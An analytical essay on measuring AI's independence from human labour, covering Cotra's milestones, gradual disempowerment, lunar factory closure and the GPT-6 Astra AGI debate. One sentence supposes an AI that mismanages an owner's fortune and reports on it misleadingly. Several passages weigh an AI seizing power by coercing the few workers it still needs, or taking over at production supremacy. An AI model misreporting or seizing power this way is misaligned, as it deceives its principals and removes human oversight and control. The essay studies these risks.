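A gaming chip that draws 300 watts uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day. In a fairly sunny place, a 400-watt solar panel might produce 1.6 kilowatt-hours a day, enough to run the AI for about five hours. Running it day and night would take five panels and some batteries, which isn't a serious obstacle. The table shows the same calculation for AIs that need more hardware, ignoring cooling and battery losses.

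| Hardware the AI needs | Power | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming chip | 0.3 kW | 5 |
| One server with eight data-centre chips | 10 kW | 150 |
| 1,000 such servers | 10 MW | 150,000 |

Solar farms with 150,000 panels exist, but the AI would have to connect one to its data centre, and find batteries for the night, within a few days. Byrnes himself estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think large language models are on the path to superintelligence. If they are right, the first AI that could rebuild industry may need much more than a gaming chip. Even if brain-like AI arrives first, early versions could be far less efficient than later ones. Another commenter expected developers to use a large computer cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

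The amount of hardware the AI needs also determines how much thinking it can do before the chips wear out. Suppose it collects 10 million chips, and each lasts for six years of constant use. It then has 60 million chip-years, which it can use quickly by running every chip at once or slowly by keeping most in storage, where they would still deteriorate, but probably more slowly. That is enough for a million engineers to work for sixty years if one chip runs one human-level mind, as Byrnes expects, but for only a thousand engineers if each mind takes 1,000 chips. Those thousand would have to relearn and rebuild an industry that now employs many times that number.

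AIs might be able to build a simpler industry. Byrnes argues that today's supply chain is so complicated because companies have optimised it for cost. Instead of today's most advanced lithography machines, AIs could use electron beams, which can draw even finer patterns. Electron beams are too slow for any company to mass-produce chips with them, but AIs in no hurry could fill enormous warehouses with the machines. The essay from AI Impacts leaves out options like this. However, lithography is only one stage of chip making, and the AIs would have to manage the others too.

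Before conceding, the reader had guessed that AIs without modern civilisation would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. Neither side worked out how long the recovery would take, so whether the old equipment would last long enough is hard to tell. Slow recovery seems plausible for the AI in Byrnes's thought experiment, but that doesn't mean a system built on today's models could do the same.

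### The objection that humans won't disappear

Many people will find it absurd to define "AGI" by what would happen if humans disappeared. Humanity is not going to vanish overnight and leave every factory intact, and a disaster bad enough to kill everyone would probably wreck a lot of machinery too. Anyone who uses such a definition can also seem to have tacitly assumed that AI will replace us.

Buterin and Cotra use the disappearance of humans as a counterfactual, a question about what would happen if something were different. The objection would be decisive if they were predicting that humans will disappear. Many ordinary words also depend on counterfactuals. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if it spends a century in a locked cabinet. Similarly, Cotra's forecast for 2036 concerns the robots, factories and skills that AI will have by then, so it could be correct even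 if humans do not disappear that year.

Companies ask similar questions about their suppliers. Suppose a car maker buys a $10 brake valve for each $25,000 car, and only one firm makes it. The valve looks unimportant in the accounts because it is only 0.04% of the car's price, but if the supplier closed tomorrow, the company couldn't finish a single car. A manager can discover this by asking what would happen if the supplier closed, without expecting it to close. Human labour could likewise shrink to a tiny share of the cost of making AI while remaining indispensable, and asking what would happen if humans disappeared would show this.

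People who dislike the morbid premise can instead ask whether AI would keep everything running if everyone retired. This test is slightly different, because retired people still need food, heating and hospitals, but it also concerns whether AI is independent of human labour.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. Intuitions about what would happen if an economy lost all its workers deserve little trust, because nobody has seen it happen. We have good evidence only about the failure of single suppliers, which has happened many times. Byrnes and his critic, both intelligent and well informed, disagreed about whether the machines would last for weeks or indefinitely. The disagreement ended when they noticed that they had imagined different power supplies.

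### Overnight removal and gradual replacement

The counterfactual is also biased, because everyone leaves at once. A power station might have 50 workers and an AI that can learn any of their jobs in a month by working alongside the person who does it. If the company replaces one worker a month, the AI will be running the station in a little over four years. If all 50 workers vanish overnight, the AI will have to learn 50 jobs at once with nobody to ask, and the station may well shut down before it has learned any of them. The counterfactual therefore measures how well the AI recovers from an emergency, and an AI that fails could still be able to run the station for decades after a proper handover.

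In other respects, a disappearance makes things easier for the AI. Nobody is left to switch it off. Customers disappear along with the workers, so the electricity that used to heat homes can power data centres once the AI restarts the grid. The AI can also take the chips from every gaming computer and the metal from every car. An AI that runs industry in a world full of people has to leave most of these resources to them. Byrnes's AI depends heavily on what people leave behind, since it uses scavenged parts for years before it can make its own.

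Gradual replacement is closer to what companies do, and it will produce most of the evidence, but it can hide some dependence on people. A station that has run without staff for ten years may have done so only because a retired engineer twice helped by phone. To find out whether it could run without such help, the owners would have to forbid these calls, even in an emergency, which they would be reluctant to do. Suddenly withdrawing help, even briefly and at a single site, can expose this dependence better than a decade of smooth running.

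### When people remain but nobody needs them

People could lose influence over society if AI took their place in the economy, even if nobody disappeared. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which AI steadily replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover. People influence these systems explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve our interests because they need our participation to function, and that AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

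A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices, and serve in its army and police. If it treats them badly enough, they can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used automated security forces would have much less to fear from its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. The comparison is useful but easy to overstate. For example, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The rulers of those two countries share much of the oil money but give citizens little say in government. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So a government that doesn't need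 its people's labour may still treat them well, but those people depend more on its goodwill or on institutions they built earlier.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose everyone in a town of 100 people earns $60,000 a year in wages, and ten of them also own all the businesses, which make another $4 million. AI then takes over all the work and raises the town's total income from $10 million to $100 million, all of which goes to the ten owners. If the town taxes this at 10% and divides the money among the other ninety, each gets about $111,000. Their income has nearly doubled, but their share of the town's income has fallen from 54% to 10%, which is a relative loss. If the owners get the tax reduced to 1%, each of the ninety receives about $11,000, less than their old wages, and the loss becomes absolute. The ninety can't threaten to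 strike, because nobody needs them to work.

Most people could lose their bargaining power as workers years before AI is self-sufficient. If AI did everything except for a few jobs in chip factories, the 10,000 people who did those jobs could demand almost anything, while billions of others would have no such leverage. AI would reach Cotra's milestone only when even those 10,000 became unnecessary.

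### Would all humans lose power?

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that power would probably end up with a few humans, such as the ten owners in the town. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies, land and computers, and AI could invest the income for them. If AIs earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest.

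The post makes a similar point about politics. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps dozens of people control the most important decisions. Truthful AI advisers would warn these people that they were about to lose control, and they would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. The post's rough guess is that if people solve alignment (getting AI to do what they want), a world in which every human loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

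This is a strong reply to the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but it does little to reassure the other ninety people in the town, as the post more or less accepts. The reply also depends heavily on alignment. An owner whose AI manages a fortune badly and gives misleading reports about it may control very little of what they own on paper. According to the post, gradual disempowerment is more plausible if AI is somewhat misaligned but does not actively seek power, though such a state would probably not last once millions of AIs were working on alignment.

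One proposed remedy is to give everyone a personal AI that represents their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that this would help only slightly, because states and corporations pursue their own goals. They would presumably have AI too, and probably more of it than a typical citizen.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about politics, arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Humans would have these powers at the start, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether votes would still count once a government no longer needed the voters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, under which people must lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules,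 so dependence on AI doesn't automatically meet this test.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as people organising against AI because they dislike where it is heading. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as inevitable. But strikes, one of the most effective forms of opposition, work only while somebody needs the strikers' labour. People who want guarantees about their place in an automated economy would therefore do better to demand them while a strike still costs someone money.

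## Measures of partial independence from humans

A test of self-sufficiency doesn't distinguish AI that could do 5% of the work of making chips from AI that could do 99.9%, because both would fail. The fall in output if everyone in an industry went on strike at once would be much more informative, because it would show how much the industry depends on people. Cotra has suggested two ways to measure partial independence, and engineers at a NASA summer study worked out another in 1980, for a factory on the Moon.

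### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, starts by asking how far output in a sector would fall if people could no longer do any of the work. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. Farmers have far better machines than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and we would starve, just as our ancestors would have.

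AI reaches what Cotra calls "adequacy" in a sector when it can produce at least a little without any human help. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, because working with them takes more resources than their help is worth. AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A person can join a computer's team without making it play worse by always deferring to the computer, but the person still uses resources such as food. Supremacy is close to Buterin's definition of superintelligence, and the "Automated Coder" milestone is roughly a parity test for programming.

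Suppose a sector makes 100 units a day. It would make 75 without people and 20 without AI. The sector is past parity because losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It has not reached supremacy because people still add 25 units.

The two losses add up to 105% because they overlap. Of every 100 units of output, AI alone makes 75, people alone make 20, and the other 5 require both. Removing AI therefore loses 80 units, and removing people loses 25. The overlap is much larger in farming. Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90% without machines, and they would fall by 100% without people.

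| Sector | Output together | Without people | Without AI or machines | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 100 | 0 | Under 10 | None |
| AI and people nearly useless apart | 100 | 5 | 3 | Parity |
| The example above | 100 | 75 | 20 | Parity |
| AI and people nearly interchangeable | 100 | 90 | 95 | Adequacy |
| A sector like chess | 100 | 105 | 1 | Supremacy |

The numbers are made up, except in the farming row. They show that parity is a poor measure of independence. Both losses start from the same total, so parity depends only on whether AI alone would produce more than people alone. The sector in the second row has reached parity even though it would lose 95% of its output without people, while the one in the fourth row would lose only 10% and hasn't reached it.

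The size of the loss without people is a more informative measure of independence than the grade. Cotra used this measure in an earlier forecast that defined the full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", but the same definition works with 10%.

### Six milestones and their dates

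Cotra applies the three grades to AI research and to the AI production stack, because she expects these two sectors to set the pace for all others. In April 2026 she thought AI agents were probably not yet adequate at research. She expected that if they replaced all the human researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been "totally shocked" to learn that they were already adequate.

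She expected research adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years later. In Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she expected supremacy within another year after parity, because millions of AI researchers would then be at work instead of thousands of human ones. That puts research supremacy in about 2031, and she expected the production milestones to come later. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* reports a similar view from an interview with her, that AI will beat the best experts at any remote task by the early 2030s and that physical automation could follow a year or two later.

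The short delay before physical automation is the most doubtful part of this schedule, for the reasons Lee gave in their debate about robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* adds that it is much easier to keep doubling output from a few hundred robots than from 500,000.

Adequacy in AI production is a lower bar than self-sufficiency. Suppose the world makes 5 million AI chips a year and a tenth of the chips in use fail each year. If AI alone could make 1% as many, or 50,000 a year, that would maintain a stock of only 500,000 chips. If running the mines, factories and power stations takes 2 million chips, AI would be adequate at production but would still die out. To survive, it would have to make 200,000 chips a year, or 4% of normal output. To grow, as Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI requires, it would have to make even more.

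Production supremacy is at the other extreme. Cotra thinks people would then be worse than useless for any physical goal whose success an alien could judge, such as mining ore or sending something to space. Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI could easily take over the world if it tried.

### What the evidence from Anthropic measures

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams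 Building AI* (2026).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its current pace Anthropic would lose without AI. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, a loss of 40%. Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the new pace could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and the same calculation gives a loss of between 7% and 52%. These estimates are probably too low, because staff already had some help from AI during the earlier period and would lose that too.

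To reach parity, AI working alone would have to keep up a pace of more than 1.2, which means making faster progress than Anthropic's staff and their AI tools made together a year earlier. METR's figures can't show whether AI could do this, because people were involved in the research throughout.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than a doubling. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need computing power as well as researchers. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to

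√(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Without extra computing power, researchers need four to nine times as much labour to make progress two to three times as fast. They need even more labour as they use up the easy ideas and good ones get harder to find, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI now makes the staff about ten times as productive. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about 12 times.

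A tenfold increase is huge, but it doesn't show that AI is even adequate. In the earlier example of a business with 100 tasks, automating 90 of them raised output tenfold, but the business still made nothing without workers. Conversely, AI might be able to do a little research alone while adding almost nothing to a good team's work. The uplift therefore measures how useful AI is, and measuring its independence requires a different experiment.

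### Would anyone notice adequacy?

Cotra expects it will be hard to tell when AI first becomes adequate at research, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI that could barely do it. Tens of thousands of agents might write huge amounts of terrible code and still advance the field slightly after several years. A month-long trial couldn't distinguish such agents from ones that were completely stuck.

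AI research is easier to test than farming or chip making because a company can copy most of what the researchers work on. It could give a large team of agents a copy of its code and a share of its chips, forbid anyone to help them for six months, and compare the resulting model with the one the agents started from, while the rest of the company carried on as usual. An improvement would be good evidence of adequacy, although a failure might only mean that six months was too short or the share of chips too small. The experiment would take chips away from the company's own research, and letting AI improve itself without supervision is risky. No company could run the same test for AI production, because it would need a spare set of mines, power stations and chip factories.

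Companies can fail to notice that they have crossed a threshold, even one that is much easier to observe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" another of its thresholds, which requires AI to have doubled the pace of progress compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably already met this second threshold.

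Both disputes are about a company that was watching for the thresholds and had all the data. Outsiders know much less, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A company that had never tried to withdraw its researchers would have no comparable data on adequacy, so the first adequate AI could easily go unnoticed for a year or more.

### How many people AI still needs

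Cotra's other measure is the number of people today's AI population needs to keep running. Cotra guesses that this number is in the tens of millions, and she would like somebody to map the whole production stack and track the number as it shrinks. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed how far it could fall before AI became fully self-sufficient.

She thinks it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people, 100,000 or 1,000. An AI that tried to seize power while it needed millions of people would have to control a population the size of a country. If it needed only a few thousand, it might be able to coerce them or find enough willing to help. At that point few people can do much to stop it, although the remaining workers might have a very strong bargaining position with an ordinary employer.

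The skills of the workers AI still depends on matter as well as their number. A thousand engineers who are the only people able to repair lithography machines could stop AI by refusing to work. Cotra also imagines a thousand unskilled workers who wear head cameras and follow AI's instructions through earpieces. They would have much less power, because almost any healthy adult could replace someone who refused. Both groups are the same size, so a useful measure would also include how long it takes to train a replacement.

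Lee agrees that AI could direct a society of people with earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But he thinks running such a society would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions. If a thousand human bodies were enough, he argues, AI could instead use a thousand bad robots and constantly repair or replace them.

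His main reason is that the leftover physical jobs are scattered around the world, so a small group of people couldn't cover them all. Suppose the production stack has 50,000 sites, and each has an hour of odd jobs a day that robots can't do. Those 50,000 hours of work would occupy 6,250 people working eight hours a day. But if each site needs somebody present at all times, covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each. The stack then needs more than 200,000 people, most of whom spend their shifts waiting.

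Remote control could reduce this number. If a person in one city could do the odd jobs through a robot at any of the 50,000 sites, the total might fall most of the way back to 6,250. This would require a robot at each site with hands good enough for the work, so the disagreement about robot bodies applies here too. Lee's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that thousands of people would be enough soon, but it doesn't show that the number must stay in the millions once such robots are common.

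Nobody has drawn the map Cotra wants, and her figure for today is a guess. Employment statistics would help, but they count everyone who works in an industry, not the smaller number it needs to keep running. Companies could learn more from strikes, holidays and night shifts, when they run with fewer people. Even so, a factory's records might not include the specialist who visits once every three years to fix a fault that nobody else understands.

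Anyone who draws the map will also have to decide whom to include. The people who maintain power stations need food, homes and doctors. If every ten essential workers need three others to look after them, and those three need support at the same rate, then 10 million essential workers become about 14 million. The number of AIs matters too. If 20 million people support 10 million copies of an AI today, and 30 million people support a billion copies in ten years, the number of people has risen even though each copy depends on far fewer of them. A fair comparison over time would count the people needed to support a fixed number of AIs.

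### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara designed a lunar factory that could build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the study's proceedings, describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon, spend a year unpacking, and then mine and refine the soil, make parts and assemble them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes one of the study's two designs as a factory that would grow outwards in a circle, which would keep transport distances short.

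If the factory made 100 tons of its own materials a year, it could double every year. By the tenth year it would have grown to 512 factories' worth of machinery, or more if the machines worked together on each copy. The team thought this was possible in theory, but the factory would have to supply everything that went into a copy. The engineers called this "closure" and divided it into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can make all its materials and parts, energy closure if it can power itself, and information closure if it can control the whole process.

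Closing every gap is hard because each new machine needs parts of its own. Suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each one requires, on average, *r* further kinds that aren't yet on the list. Those need more parts in turn. As long as *r* is less than 1, the full list comes to

1,000 / (1 − *r*)

The list has 2,000 kinds of part when *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't achieve closure. The team pointed out that the list must end somewhere, because the world's industry, with people running it, already makes all its own machines. But nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say where the AI production stack ends.

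Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90% to 96% closure was possible, but for factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. For its own factory, the team thought that full closure was possible in principle, but that 90% to 95% might be more economical.

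The team's raw material calculations show why. The team compared the lunar factory with two estimates based on what American industry used, and worked out how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get all the chemical elements it needed.

| What the factory consists of | Chemical elements | Soil per kg of factory for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials in the team's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
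| Average mix of non-fuel materials used in the US in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| A fuller range of materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kg of soil was enough for about 90% closure. The last tenth took ten to a thousand times as much material because some elements are very rare in lunar soil. The simplest design needed the least, so engineers can make closure easier by avoiding rare elements instead of finding better ways to extract them.

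### Why 96% may not be enough

A factory that makes 96 tons of a 100-ton copy of itself still needs the other 4 tons to finish it. If it has 20 tons of imported parts in store when deliveries stop, it can build only five more copies. After that, the existing machines will fail one by one as their bearings and electronics wear out. This is another case of the weak links that economists describe, but measuring closure by mass makes the dependence especially easy to overlook. A 100 kg robot that can't move without its 50-gram imported control chip is still 99.95% local by mass.

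Even if the imported share stays at 4%, the tonnage needed from Earth grows with the number of factories. The first copy needs only 4 tons, but once there are 512 factories and each makes a copy, they need 2,048 tons in a single year. If the number of factories keeps doubling, they will outgrow any fixed supply of vitamin parts unless their designers keep raising closure.

*Are self replicating machines feasible* says self-replication requires nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information, including the tools that make each part. A 2016 paper by researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, described by Clark in *Import AI 480*, suggests reaching it gradually. Rockets would have to land as little as 12 metric tons on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines would make simple things, such as gases, crude alloys and solar cells. By the third generation, the robots' frames would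 come from local materials, but their cameras, computers, motors and sensors would still come from Earth. The factories would make all their own electronics only in the sixth and last generation.

### Closure for AI

Closure applies to AI only by analogy. The NASA team was designing a factory on the Moon, where anything from outside had to arrive by rocket, so outside inputs were easy to list. For an AI population on Earth, "outside" has to mean people, and their contributions are mixed into every stage of production. If robots mine the quartz and make the chips but a person changes the factory's air filters, it isn't obvious what share of each chip the AI has supplied.

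Chips also matter more to an AI industry than to lunar factories. Lunar factories could import chips for decades because they are light, and under the 2016 plan the first ones made on the Moon would be crude but good enough for the machines there. AI can't run without chips, and crude ones might be able to control a digger but not run the AI model needed to choose where to dig. An AI industry that made everything except advanced chips might score above 99% for self-sufficiency by mass and still be unable to replace the hardware its AIs ran on.

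Unlike supplies, radio signals weigh nothing, so the NASA team could let people or computers on Earth supervise the factory at little cost. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the Tukey ratio, which divides the mass of a factory's outside supplies by the mass of everything it needs. If robots made every part of a chip factory but a few engineers in Taiwan still had to choose the machine settings, the ratio would be zero, the best possible score, even though the factory would stop producing good chips if the engineers left.

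The analogy is still useful for finding what AI lacks. Without removing any human workers, engineers can compare parts lists with what automated factories make. The team asked whether its own factory could make every part, in large enough quantities and fast enough, and the same questions would work for AI.

Ranking the missing inputs by how long AI could keep running without them would make more sense than ranking them by weight. Today, the people who keep the electricity grid working would rank near the top, since their absence would affect AI within days. The people who make new chips would rank much lower, because existing chips should last for years. Stock levels and maintenance records could be used to estimate many of these times, but they would be little help with know-how that nobody has written down.

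## GPT-6 Astra: one model judged by several definitions

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and thought that either the model before Astra, Astra itself or the model after it would cross most people's threshold.

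Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had announced it twice before, according to Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he didn't mention that test in September. The head of Crusoe, which built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra, had called the site "the birthplace of AGI", and Huang's post was a reply. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). None of this makes the claim false, but the post offered little evidence beyond the number of chips.

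AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (10 September 2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web wrote that Brockman had used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but even if he did, the phrase sets no threshold.

OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with one another. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay, Altman had said about a week earlier that OpenAI was not quite there, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, put its progress at 80%. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level concept.

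### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In a tentative first reaction to the model, reproduced in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that it looked like a genuine advance, but that he expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

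Two Australian academics gave different reasons for doubt in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such failure rules out AGI only under definitions that require AI to match *all* human abilities. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, or smarter at what. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. That is a good reason to withhold judgement, but it weakens the claim that Astra isn't AGI as much as the claim that it is.

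Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the announcement came years late. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the first large language models. He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that those models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word requires broad knowledge of the world, so a model that learns to do it well can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. By this standard Astra is an AGI, but so were earlier models that could barely do arithmetic.

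Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. He still thought it lacked a creative spark.

### Two scores on the same games

The claims about Astra drew heavily on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. It therefore counts how many actions a player needs, and it tested about 500 members of the public for comparison.

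ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores, from two different software setups.

| Setup | What the model keeps between requests | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to write down | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Adapted to OpenAI's models | Its hidden reasoning too, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The setup affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. In the adapted setup, Astra scored at least 96.7% even with its reasoning turned down or off, while its scores in the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the adapted setup, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more trial and error than people, even once it could solve the games.

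The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing Astra with human players, who could remember their thoughts between moves. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that setup too. Both scores come from the same model, so the combination of Astra and its software produced the extra 37 points.

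Even the higher score doesn't satisfy ARC Prize's own definition, which covers any skill a human can learn. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

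By November, Astra's near-perfect score was no longer unusual. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Anyone who calls one of them AGI because of its score on these games would have to explain why the others aren't AGI too.

### Computer use and office work

Astra's results on practical work are lower, although they rose quickly. OpenAI's launch post reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The test gives partial credit, so Astra didn't necessarily finish 72.6% of the tasks. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, up from Sol's 18.1%. It also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (55.5%) and Sol (53.6%).

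The same launch post includes a broad index of model performance compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61.2 on it, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Claude Opus 5 (63.1) and Claude Fable 5 (62.1). Astra led on many individual tests, but if AGI means general ability across a range of tests, Anthropic's models had at least as good a claim to it at launch.

Huxiu reports that the time Astra can work independently falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The second figure is usually more relevant to an employer, and even an 80% success rate would be too low for payroll work. But the researcher Ethan Mollick, who had early access, found that Astra could carry out complex, worthwhile projects over several days. OpenAI also showed it pausing after 20 seconds to ask a career changer which industry their job-search website was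 for, whereas the previous model had worked for 13 minutes without asking. Stopping to ask a good question makes an AI less autonomous in a literal sense, but it also makes the AI much easier to leave alone with a task.

Some evidence in the debate came from models older than Astra. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI, and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. For Turing's conversation test, the AGI Society could cite only results from GPT models older than Astra.

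Evidence from a stronger model can make Astra look more capable than it is. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society rightly treats this as evidence of what OpenAI can build, and warns against crediting the whole achievement to Astra.

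### The ten tasks

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI manages eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it doesn't.

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robots. They allow some tailoring to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. A panel of judges will decide the bet.

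| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies; master the basics of almost any new video game |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| Best humans | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard discoveries; convert published proofs into a form computers can check |

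An AI that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the last four. Forrester objects that this looks more like superintelligence than AGI. It is also a higher bar than the well-educated adult Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard, since such an adult has probably never won an Oscar. (Marcus is one of their co-authors.) The bet may still be a good one because a system that passed would be hard to dismiss, but a system could easily be general and still fail.

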